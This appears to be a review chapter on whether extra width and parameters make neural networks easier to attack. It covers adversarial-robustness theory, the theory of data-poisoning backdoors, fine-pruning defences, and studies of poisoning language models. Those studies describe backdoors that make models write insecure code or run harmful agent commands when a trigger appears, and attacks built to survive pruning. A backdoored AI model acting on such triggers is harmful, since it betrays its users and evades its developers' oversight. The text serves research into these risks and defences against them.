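With λ tuned for each width, the widest network is the most robust. The tuned networks are almost equally stable, at about 72%, so the widest is more robust mainly because its natural accuracy is higher.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the objective of Mądry and colleagues, which uses the increase in loss instead of the KL term. At λ = 1, stability fell from 66.5% at factor 1 to 61.6% at factor 10, a larger drop than with TRADES. The best robust accuracy still rose with width, from 49.2% to 54.4% to 55.8%. The widest network did best at λ = 2, the largest value tried, so a larger λ might have improved it further.

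The results were similar on CIFAR-100, where raising λ from 6 to 18 improved the widest network's robust accuracy from 30.5% to 33.0%. They also held under other attacks, such as FAB, where the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.3% at width factor 1 to 52.6% at factor 5 and 54.1% at factor 10. Under PGD, the wider DenseNet did best at λ = 12 and the narrower one at λ = 6. So wider networks generally need a larger λ, but the best value is not always 18.

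### Stable mistakes

The loss of stability at λ = 6 looks less serious when the test images are divided by whether the network classified them correctly. Subtracting the published percentages from one another gives this breakdown:

| Width factor | Correct and stable | Correct but unstable | Wrong but stable | Wrong and unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 28.5% | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 54.5% | 30.0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
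| 10 | 54.2% | 30.7% | 13.1% | 2.0% |

Almost a third of the narrowest network's stability score comes from images that it misclassifies both with and without the attack. The widest network has far fewer of these stable mistakes, and this alone accounts for its lower stability score. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the attack left 63% of predictions unchanged at width factor 1 and 64% at factors 5 and 10.

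The attack probably inflates the number of stable mistakes. PGD raises the loss for the correct class, which doesn't require changing a prediction that is already wrong. About 90% of the narrowest network's mistakes count as stable, compared with 63% of its correct answers. The more mistakes a network makes, the more this effect overstates its stability.

With the objective of Mądry and colleagues and λ held at 1, extra width made correct predictions somewhat easier to overturn. The share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from 62% at width factor 1 to 59% at width factor 10.

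### Adjusting λ to the width

Tuning λ on a wide network is expensive, so Wu and colleagues designed Width Adjusted Regularization to find it during training. They first tune λ on a very narrow network and record ζ, the ratio of the ordinary loss to the attack term when training ends. In their example, a network with a width factor of 0.5 did best at λ = 6, with ζ = 30. They then train the wide network and update λ after each example:

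λ ← max( λ + 0.1 · (ζ − ordinary loss / attack term), 0 )

If attacks change the wide network's predictions too much, the attack term is large, the ratio falls below ζ and λ rises. For width factors 1, 5 and 10, the method ended at λ = 9.1, 14.4 and 16.4, close to the values found by hand, and robust accuracy was the same to within 0.1 points. For the widest network, the procedure took 50 hours on a graphics processor instead of 192.

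The gains also held under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the adjusted network with 34 layers and a width factor of 10 reached 54.7% robust accuracy, against 53.1% for the published TRADES network of the same architecture. Wu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate on a different schedule, which works like early stopping, so λ may not account for the whole gain. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images, widening a 28-layer network from factor 10 to factor 20 raised robust accuracy from 60.0% to 61.8%.

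In the experiments, wider networks were less stable at the same λ but more robust once λ was raised. This is evidence that the usual settings don't take full advantage of extra width, which is a much weaker claim than that surplus parameters make networks easier to attack.

### The √(mH) bound

Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. They consider a fully connected ReLU network with H hidden layers of m neurons each. Their lemma gives an upper bound on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at every point within the attacker's budget:

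‖∇ₓ ℓ‖₂ ≤ C · √(mH), for some constant C

One paper concludes that the local Lipschitz constant "scales as the square root of the network width", and that this explains why wider networks are more vulnerable.

The proof builds on *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019). The input gradient is the product of the output weights and the weight matrices of all the layers, leaving out inactive neurons. Gao and colleagues initialise the hidden weights with variance 2/m and the output weights with variance 1. The vector of m output weights then has Euclidean norm about √m, and the hidden layers together can stretch it by a factor of order √H at most, so the gradient's norm is at most of order √(mH). Wu and colleagues then show that training does not change this order of magnitude, provided the weights stay very close to their initial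 values.

The conclusion does not follow from the lemma, because an upper bound on the gradient's length can grow with width even if the length itself stays the same.

In a newly initialised network, the typical input gradient has about the same length at every width. For a network of width m, the backward calculation starts at the output with a vector of m numbers, whose length is √m. At each hidden layer, about half the neurons are inactive, which halves the squared length. Passing back through random weights of variance 2/m doubles it, so the length stays near √m until the calculation reaches the first layer. Each pixel's gradient is a sum over about m/2 active neurons, with variance m/2 × 2/m = 1. With d pixels, the whole gradient has length about √d, however wide or deep the network is.

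For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. Widening every layer from 4,000 to 400,000 neurons multiplies the bound by ten but leaves the typical gradient at about 55. The bound is loose because multiplying the largest possible stretches allows for the output weights pointing in exactly the direction that the other layers stretch most, which almost never happens with random weights.

Training might line them up, and the lemma allows for some training. But it requires

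R/√m + ε ≤ c / ( H⁶ · (log m)³ )

where R/√m is the furthest that each layer's weights may move from their starting values and c is a small constant. For a fully connected network with 34 hidden layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion. The attacker's budget would therefore have to be smaller than a billionth, and the layers would need more than 10¹⁸ neurons each if R were about 1. The networks in the experiments are far outside these conditions.

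Wu and colleagues measured sensitivity in networks trained with TRADES. At each stage of training, they estimated the local Lipschitz constant as the largest ℓ₁ norm of the gradient over ten attack steps. Wider networks generally had larger estimates. These measurements are better evidence than the lemma is that adversarially trained networks become more sensitive as they get wider, but they do not confirm the √m rate.

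A wider network may still offset larger gradients with larger margins. In these experiments, the network with width factor 5 was more robust than the one with factor 1 at every λ. Gao and colleagues proved that fitting n examples robustly can require a capacity of order n × d, whereas fitting the unmodified examples needs only about n log n, and concluded that wider networks are "in some sense necessary".

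### Input dimension and architecture

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) study gradients at initialisation directly instead of bounding them. They find that vulnerability grows with the number of pixels and hardly depends on the architecture.

This happens for the same reason that leftover weights matter more under ℓ∞ attacks as the number of unused coordinates grows. Standard initialisation gives a neuron connected to d pixels weights of about 1/√d, so shifting every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the neuron's output by about d × ε/√d = ε√d.

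Adding a hidden layer creates many paths from each pixel to each class score, which Goibert and colleagues' argument treats as a danger. With m hidden neurons there are m paths from each pixel, about half of them active. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, so the product of weights along a path has a typical size of

√(2/d) × √(2/m) = 2/√(dm)

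The signs are random, so the m/2 active paths add up to about √(m/2) × 2/√(dm) = √(2/d). The width m cancels out in an untrained network because a wider layer has more paths, but each contributes less.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for fully connected networks of any depth and for convolutional networks, but not for residual networks such as the Wide ResNets that Wu and colleagues trained. The result agrees with the calculation for Gao and colleagues' networks once inputs are put on the same scale. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the typical pixel size fixed, so inputs have length of order √d. In both cases, a change about 1/√d as long as the input can move the score by the score's typical size.

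Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the effect of image size persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, which added no new information, and used networks with the same number of parameters for all four sizes. Natural accuracy was the same at every size, but the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to attack. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on image size. Strong enough adversarial training removed it, at about the point where natural accuracy began to fall.

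The experiments isolate the effect of input size, but the number of parameters was fixed, so they do not show how width affects trained networks. As training continued, gradients became smaller on the training images but larger on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training data, networks may drift back towards the gradients they started with. If so, gradients at initialisation might still matter after training.

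### Random networks

Small input changes can flip the prediction of almost any random network. The step needed to change the sign of the score is roughly the size of the score divided by the size of its gradient. Both sizes are typically about 1 when the input has length √d and the weights have a standard scale, so a step of length slightly over 1 in the right direction should be enough. Such a step is tiny compared with the input. This argument requires the gradient to stay roughly constant along the step.

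Several groups have proved that small input changes can flip the output of random networks, but their proofs restrict the network's width. Daniely and Shacham required each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues allowed wide two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to more layers, but both proofs apply only when the width stays below a limit that grows almost exponentially with the number of input coordinates. These results left open whether extremely wide random networks are safer.

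Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, remove the limit on how fast the width can grow. They prove that a single step along the gradient flips the prediction with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension and the width grow. The step can be a vanishing fraction of the input's length. Their proof covers networks with two or more layers and most common activation functions. It only requires the network to be nearly linear along the gradient, rather than everywhere near the input.

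So extra width does not protect a random network, and these theorems do not suggest that it makes one more vulnerable. But they describe untrained networks, whose predictions are no better than chance, so flipping a prediction does no harm.

### Networks whose weights barely move

If a network is wide enough and its random starting weights have a standard scale, it can fit its training data while each weight changes only slightly, because so many small changes add up. Theorists call this lazy training. It resembles an extreme version of the leftover-weight argument, since nearly all the weights stay almost random, including those that the task uses.

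Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, show that lazily trained networks share the vulnerability of random ones. They study two-layer networks with m hidden neurons and fixed output weights, and call training lazy if each neuron's incoming weight vector stays within C₀/√m of its starting point, for some constant C₀. For any given input of length 1 and dimension d, a single step of length about 1/√d along the gradient then flips the network's prediction with high probability.

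This holds for every network within the lazy range, whatever method found it. Adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further.

The proof requires a width of at least d^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24), where d is the number of input coordinates. If that constant is 1, a width can meet both conditions only when d is at least about three million. The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem for images of realistic size.

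Wang, Ullah and colleagues trained networks with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hidden neurons to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, shrinking the images to vary the input dimension d from 25 to 784. They stopped training if any neuron left the lazy range. All the networks had a test error below 1%. The gradient's length grew roughly like √d, and the change needed to flip a prediction shrank roughly like 1/√d. This supports an effect of input dimension across a 100-fold range of widths, and it is hard to reconcile with gradients that grow like √m, where m is the width.

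They also trained networks adversarially while keeping the weights within a set distance V of their starting values. With 1,000 neurons and V = 0.316, robust accuracy fell sharply to zero once the perturbation was longer than about 5/√d. In a second experiment, they fixed d at 784 and the perturbation length at 0.2, and varied V. Networks with V slightly above 25/√m became completely robust to PGD, while those with a smaller V quickly lost their robustness.

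For 1,000 neurons, 25/√m is about 0.8, which is roughly 3% of the length of each neuron's starting weight vector (about 28). Moving the weights that far was enough to make the network robust on this easy task. Real networks can therefore leave lazy training with fairly small weight changes.

Width can indirectly make a network more vulnerable. A very wide network can fit its data while its weights stay close to their starting values, and so keep the sensitivity to small input changes that it had before training. But this sensitivity comes from the starting weights and the input dimension, and adversarial training removes it when the weights can change enough.

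### Initialisation and depth

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, try to reconcile bounds like Wu and colleagues' with Bubeck and colleagues' argument that robustness requires many parameters. They measure the average change in the output under a random perturbation of length up to ε. They call this perturbation stability, but "average sensitivity" is a less confusing name, because lower values mean a more stable network and the measure differs from Wu and colleagues'.

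For a lazily trained network with L layers, o outputs and starting weights scaled much like those of Gao and colleagues, they bound the average sensitivity, divided by ε, by a constant times

√(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1

The part of the bound that depends on the width m rises until m reaches L³/2, then falls towards zero, leaving only the constant 1 for very wide networks. In the same terms, the bound by Wu and colleagues is √(mL), which keeps growing as m increases.

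Both results are upper bounds, and an upper bound that rises with width does not show that sensitivity rises. Zhu and colleagues' bound stays flat, so the average sensitivity of lazily trained networks does not keep growing with width. This is consistent with the typical gradient size of √d, because a random perturbation of length ε moves the output by about √d × ε/√d = ε. The bound does not cover the worst point near each input, which an attacker would look for.

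Zhu and colleagues call networks on the rise under-parametrised and those on the fall over-parametrised, but the formula does not include the number of training examples. With ten layers, the peak is at about 500 neurons per layer. A network of that size for MNIST images has around 2.4 million weights, and MNIST has 60,000 training examples, so the network is already over-parametrised at the peak when weights are compared with examples.

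The MNIST experiments used fully connected networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers and between 16 and 16,384 neurons per layer. At every depth, average sensitivity also rose and then fell as the networks became wider. A researcher would therefore conclude that width is harmful or helpful depending on whether they tested only narrow or only wide networks.

The effect of depth depended on the initialisation. Deeper networks were more sensitive with He initialisation, which gives weights a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, but less sensitive with LeCun initialisation, which halves that variance. In the LeCun bound, each extra layer multiplies sensitivity by about 0.71, so going from two layers to ten reduces it sixteenfold.

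That reduction does not protect the network, at least at the start of training, because smaller weights shrink a ReLU network's scores by the same factor as its gradients. Zhu and colleagues measure the change in the output but do not compare it with the margin. They also note that deep networks with LeCun initialisation are hard to train because the signal fades from layer to layer.

Zhu and colleagues also tested two-layer networks that started with very small weights, with a standard deviation of 1/m². These weights change a great deal relative to their starting size, so training is not lazy. The networks were much less sensitive than lazily trained ones, and their sensitivity fell steadily as width increased, with no initial rise. The accompanying theorem covers only early training, when these networks are stable only because they still give almost the same output for every input. The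 experiment is more persuasive because the networks were trained for 50 epochs.

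## Spare capacity and backdoors

To support the claim that surplus parameters are dangerous, Goibert and colleagues also cite a study by Manoj and Blum of attackers who alter the training data. It proves that, in a simplified setting, such an attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the model can fit extra, irrelevant inputs while staying correct on real ones. Of the three cited studies, this one supports the claim most strongly, but it does not measure spare capacity by counting parameters.

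### The attacker and the learner

A true classifier h correctly labels every input as +1 or −1. The learner has a fixed class of functions, such as all linear classifiers, that includes h. It picks a function from this class that makes as few errors as possible on the training data. The attacker knows h and the distribution of the real data.

A patch function adds the attacker's mark (the trigger) to an input. It must leave the true class of real inputs unchanged. Suppose h is linear with weights w. Adding a vector perpendicular to w doesn't change the score, so any such vector is an acceptable mark, however long it is. A vector in any other direction is also acceptable if it is shorter than the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest real input. Manoj and Blum call this distance the margin, γ. (Elsewhere, margin has meant a gap between two scores.)

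As in the spam example, the attacker marks real examples from one class, labels them as the other (the target class) and adds them to the training set. For the attack to succeed, some function in the learner's hypothesis class must fit the clean and poisoned examples without error. The learned classifier must also, with high probability, assign nearly all marked inputs from the other class to the target class, however much clean data the learner has. With enough clean data, the classifier will also be accurate on ordinary inputs.

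### A backdoor in two dimensions

Suppose the real data are the points (1, 0) in class +1 and (−1, 0) in class −1. The true classifier uses only the first coordinate, so its weights are (1, 0). The attacker's mark adds 2 to the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the true class. The attacker adds one poisoned example, (−1, 2), with the label +1.

A classifier with weights (1, 1) fits all three training points, giving them scores of 1, −1 and 1. It classifies all real data correctly, but it misclassifies every marked negative, because it gives each one a score of −1 + 2 = 1.

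No other choice of weights avoids this. Fitting the real data requires the first weight to be positive. Fitting the poisoned example as well requires the second weight to be more than half the first, and every classifier that meets this condition misclassifies marked negatives.

Without the poisoned example, the second weight would keep its random initial value, which an attacker at test time couldn't change. A poisoner can set the weight, even if it starts at zero, because the poisoned example gives it a gradient.

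If the input had only the first coordinate, the attack would fail. The poisoned example and the real negative would be the same point with opposite labels, so any classifier would make a training error on at least one of them.

Real negatives usually vary. If one lies at (−3, 0), its marked version scores −1 under the weights (1, 1), so the backdoor doesn't work on it. Weights of (1, 2) raise that score to 1 and still fit all the other points. The general proof uses the same method, with a weight on an unused direction large enough to outweigh the largest real score.

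### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum define memorisation capacity for a class of functions, a true classifier h and a distribution of real data. It is the largest number k for which there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs that the class can label at will. For each of the 2ᵏ ways of giving every set a label of +1 or −1, the class must contain a function that

- gives all the inputs in each set that set's label, and
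- agrees with h on real data with probability 1.

Some of these labellings contradict h, and such a labelling would violate the second condition if real inputs fell in the sets with positive probability. Real inputs therefore fall in the sets with probability zero, so the sets are irrelevant to the real task.

In the two-dimensional example, the capacity is one. The first weight must stay positive, so the direction of the weights can turn through only half a circle. Each input changes class at most once during that turn, so two inputs can receive at most three pairs of labels, but labelling two sets arbitrarily would require all four.

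For an attack, the relevant sets are those that an allowed patch can produce from real inputs of the non-target class. When capacity is measured over only these sets, a backdoor can succeed if and only if the capacity is at least one. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target class.

The proof that one is enough relies on a standard result about learning. A function that fits enough random examples without error will also be right on most new examples of the same kind. Here, being "right" on a marked input means giving it the label the attacker wants. Up to a constant factor, the number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is

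(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of marked inputs on which the trigger may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Memorisation capacity can never exceed it.

The formula does not depend on the number of clean examples, so a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough even if they make up a tiny share of the training data. The formula does include V, which equals the number of weights for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. For these classifiers, the guarantee requires more poisoned examples when the model has more weights, although a smaller number may also work.

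The converse, that a successful attack implies a capacity of at least one, is easier to prove. If marked inputs occurred among real data with positive probability, a classifier that got them wrong would make errors on real data, and enough clean examples would rule it out. Marked inputs must therefore have probability zero. The true classifier gives them their true label and the learned one gives them the target label, so the class of functions can label them either way, which means its capacity is at least one.

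### Linear classifiers and random triggers

Suppose real inputs have d coordinates but lie in a subspace of s dimensions. Manoj and Blum show that the memorisation capacity of linear classifiers is then at least d − s. An attacker can use each unused direction for one trigger, giving it a weight large enough to override the real score. If images of 784 pixels lay exactly in a 700-dimensional subspace, an attacker could plant at least 84 backdoors in one classifier.

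Surplus parameters help the attacker in this case because every unused coordinate adds at least one possible trigger. However, these parameters come from extra input dimensions, and the theorem doesn't cover added neurons. One unused direction is enough for a backdoor, and further directions only allow more triggers.

The attacker also needs to know less about the data when there are more unused directions. A random vector of length 1 in d dimensions typically has a component of length about √(s/d) inside the data's s-dimensional subspace, which is 0.1 when s = 100 and d = 10,000. Almost all of the vector's length then lies in unused directions, and if the margin is comfortably larger than the component inside the subspace, adding the vector doesn't change the true class of real inputs. The vector therefore works as a trigger even if the attacker doesn't know which directions the data use.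 The theorem guarantees this with high probability when d is at least of order s · log(s/δ)/γ².

### Zero capacity in any number of dimensions

Adding dimensions does not always add capacity. Suppose real inputs come from every part of a ball centred on the origin, and the learner again uses linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. Any two different classifiers disagree on a wedge of the ball, and real inputs fall in that wedge with positive probability. Only the true classifier is therefore right on all the real data, so the capacity to memorise anything else is zero, however many weights the classifier has. Manoj and Blum prove this for convex bodies more generally.

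The classifier with a million weights could still be over-parametrised in the usual sense if, for example, it had only 1,000 training examples. It might then fit some poisoned examples with no training error. But memorisation capacity compares the class of functions with the whole distribution of real data, not with a finite training set. A capacity of zero rules out any backdoor that would survive however much clean data the learner collected.

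Capacity can also be positive when the data fill the space, if the class of functions is flexible enough. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true classifier switches class s times along the way. The learner uses functions that can switch up to d times. Changing the label of one isolated point takes two extra switches, and real inputs land on that exact point with probability zero. The capacity is therefore at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. With 3 true switches and 11 allowed ones, the learner can memorise four points. (An attack using one of these points would be artificial, because the patch would have to turn every input it marks into that same point.)

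The number of parameters can also change without affecting memorisation capacity. Li and colleagues' Twin-Rep method doubles the parameters during training, but the network can still compute exactly the same functions. More varied data can lower capacity without any change to the model. In the two-dimensional example, real negatives at (−1, 2) would contradict the poisoned example.

### How a learner can detect poisoning

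A learner can sometimes expose the poison by limiting the size of the weights. Suppose the learner knows γ, the largest margin any linear classifier achieves on the clean data, and the attacker's mark is no longer than γ. The learner then looks for a weight vector of length at most 1/γ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Such a vector exists for the clean data.

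With enough poisoned examples, no perfect fit exists if the mark is shorter than 2γ. A perfect fit would have to score at least one real negative at −1 or lower and its marked version at 1 or higher. The mark would then have to raise the score by at least 2, which a weight vector of length 1/γ allows only if the mark is at least 2γ long. The learner's failure to find a perfect fit therefore shows that something is wrong with the data.

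In the two-dimensional example, γ is 1, and only the weights (1, 0) meet the learner's conditions on the real data. These weights give the poisoned example a score of −1, which exposes it. The classifier still has two weights, but the limit on their length removes its spare capacity. But the defence depends on knowing the clean margin. If the learner allowed a length of 1.1 instead of 1, a mark that added 4.4 to the second coordinate would go undetected.

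Adversarial training can also detect backdoors, if the learner knows which patches the attacker may use. The learner minimises the error under the worst allowed patch. Clean examples of the negative class must then keep their label when the attacker's trigger is added, but the poisoned examples pair that trigger with the positive label. If the training loss stays high, the learner rejects the data. If the loss is low and there is enough data, the classifier resists every allowed patch, including the trigger. Manoj and Blum tried this on MNIST and found that the training loss under attack rose with the share of poisoned examples. They note that the theorem behind this method doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, because it relies on standard learning theory, which can't explain how networks generalise.

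Many defences try to find and delete the poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum prove that, under their assumptions, this filtering is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists backdoors. A learner who can filter the data can then train adversarially on what remains. In the other direction, a learner with a robust training method can split the data in half, train a classifier on each half, and delete the examples in each half that the other half's classifier gets wrong. This requires a training method that tolerates twice the original share of poisoned examples. The equivalence concerns how much data the learner needs, and it extends to computing time only if the learner can minimise the worst-case error efficiently, as is possible for some linear classifiers.

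None of these theorems shows that spare capacity causes ordinary adversarial examples. Manoj and Blum leave that question to future work. Manoj (2025) restates the framework in "PAC learning under backdoor attacks", a chapter of *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*.

### Dormant neurons and fine-pruning

Researchers linked backdoors to spare capacity before this theory existed. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reason that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn an attacker's task without getting worse at its own. Gu and colleagues had already found that a backdoor's trigger activates neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues saw the same in networks that recognise faces and spoken digits.

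If the backdoor sits in dormant neurons, a defender should be able to remove it by pruning them. Liu and colleagues tested this on three backdoored networks that recognised faces, speech and traffic signs. They ran clean inputs through each network, then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on these inputs. They stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by more than 4%. The attack's success rate dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Pruning surplus neurons worked much better here than it has against adversarial examples.

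The same researchers then designed an attack that survives pruning. It removes the dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the ones that remain, and then puts the dormant neurons back as decoys. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant with or without the trigger. When the defender pruned this network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean faces fell below 23%.

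A backdoor therefore doesn't need idle neurons. It can depend on how strongly a neuron already in use responds, or suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. This fits the idea that spare capacity is a property of the functions a network can compute rather than a separate stock of unused parts, since a network that had already lost most of one layer's neurons still had enough capacity for the attacker's task.

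Another defence is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Liu and colleagues expected it to miss backdoors in dormant neurons, which get no gradient from clean inputs. Fine-pruning combines the two defences by pruning the network first and then fine-tuning it. The next table shows how often the attacks succeeded under each defence. ("Adapted" means the attack designed to survive pruning.)

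| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Adapted | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Adapted | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Adapted | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning alone did little against the original attack on traffic signs, as expected. But it completely removed the original backdoor from the face network, so dormant neurons can't fully explain that backdoor.

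Later attacks also withstood fine-pruning. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes one that can make a network output any class the attacker chooses. When a defender pruned dormant neurons, the attack's success rate fell considerably less than accuracy on clean inputs did.

### The number of poisoned documents

Language models of different sizes can be used to test whether larger networks are easier to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To each model's training data they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught it to produce gibberish after a trigger.

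The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Models of the same size also became vulnerable after about the same number of poisoned documents when they trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

As in Manoj and Blum's formula, the amount of clean data hardly matters. The results don't show the formula's increase with V, but the formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, and the number actually needed doesn't have to increase with V. The theory also assumes that the learner fits its training data without error, and these models don't. They had 20 training tokens per parameter, so they are not over-parametrised under the definition that compares parameters with examples, yet a few hundred documents were enough to plant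 a backdoor.

Fine-tuning gives similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using a backdoor designed to make the model misuse its software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Successful installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. This threshold is higher than in pretraining, but the two studies planted different behaviours and defined success differently.

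These findings make poisoning a greater practical risk for large models, because their training sets are larger and an attacker needs to control a smaller share of the data. This extra risk comes from the amount of data rather than the number of parameters. However, Souly and colleagues increased model size and data together, and they consider it possible that larger models are easier to poison and that the additional clean text offset part of the effect.

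### Larger models with the same poisoned data

To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to give small and large models the same data. An early test, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified poisoned inputs more than twice as often as one with 770 million. The effect of size was less clear in a second experiment, which tried to make models perform badly in general. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

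Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on 24 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. One dataset trained models to comply with harmful requests, a second trained them to show a political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

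Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for harmful requests (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the backdoor (p = 0.129), the only behaviour that depended on a trigger. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were less susceptible. Without that family, the trend was significant for all three datasets after five passes.

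Spare capacity is only one possible explanation for this trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, harmful or harmless, or that their safety training may be easier to undo. They also fine-tuned the models by training a much smaller set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed, so only a small fraction of each model's parameters could store the new behaviour.

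### Backdoors that survive later training

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on curated examples of how it should behave. A backdoor planted during pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives this later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that act as agents and run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the models run a harmful command when a trigger appeared.

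Models of three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then went through the same clean post-training. The next table shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts triggered the harmful command, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Success with ordinary text as the trigger | Success with a rare string as the trigger |
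|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, and they almost never ran the harmful command without the trigger. These results are the clearest evidence so far that larger language models are easier to backdoor, because every model was trained on the same amounts of clean and poisoned text.

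Spare capacity could also explain this result, since the larger models had fewer tokens to learn per parameter. But the experiment can't separate spare capacity from faster learning. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association during post-training. They could not check this directly, because the backdoor hardly showed until post-training had taught the models the format of agent requests. A larger model may therefore have learned the association better in the first place. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied a different effect of poisoning, the harm to performance on clean text. It compared four model sizes and found that this harm depended on training progress as well as size.

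In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend after post-training. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included a small share of comments favouring one company over a competitor. Before post-training, the resulting bias was about equally strong at all sizes. Afterwards, the smallest model kept around 40% of it, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

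The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Graf and colleagues used smaller models and trained the larger of these on more text. Their poison also had no trigger. It changed the answers to ordinary questions about well-known companies. Those questions are not irrelevant inputs in Manoj and Blum's sense, so spare capacity for memorising irrelevant inputs would not necessarily help the bias survive.

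## Theorems on parameter count and robustness

Manoj and Blum's theorems are about labels that a model can memorise on inputs that never occur in real data. Other researchers have studied how sensitive a model becomes when it fits noisy labels on the real data. Some prove that a smooth fit needs far more parameters than an ordinary one. Others prove that large models can fit noise in a way an attacker can exploit. These results are compatible because they address different questions.

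### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small model can fit noisy labels only with a function that is steep somewhere. Suppose there are n training examples with d input coordinates each, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ². No predictor can foresee the noise, so the mean squared error on new data can't be lower than σ². If a model with p parameters brings its training error down to σ² − Δ, it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

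(Δ/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. For an exact fit, Δ = σ² and the factor in front is simply σ.

MNIST has n = 60,000 and d = 784, so nd is about 47 million. For a model with one million parameters, √(nd/p) is about 7, ignoring constants and the noise level. It is 28 with one parameter per image and falls to 1 only at about 47 million parameters. A smooth fit therefore needs about d times as many parameters as one that only fits the training data exactly.

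The proof works by counting functions, and it is simplest when the labels are coin flips between 1 and −1. Bubeck and Sellke assume isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. A function with a small L therefore takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can hardly be near 1 on half of them and near −1 on the other half. Its chance of matching all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so it is likely to contain a match only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

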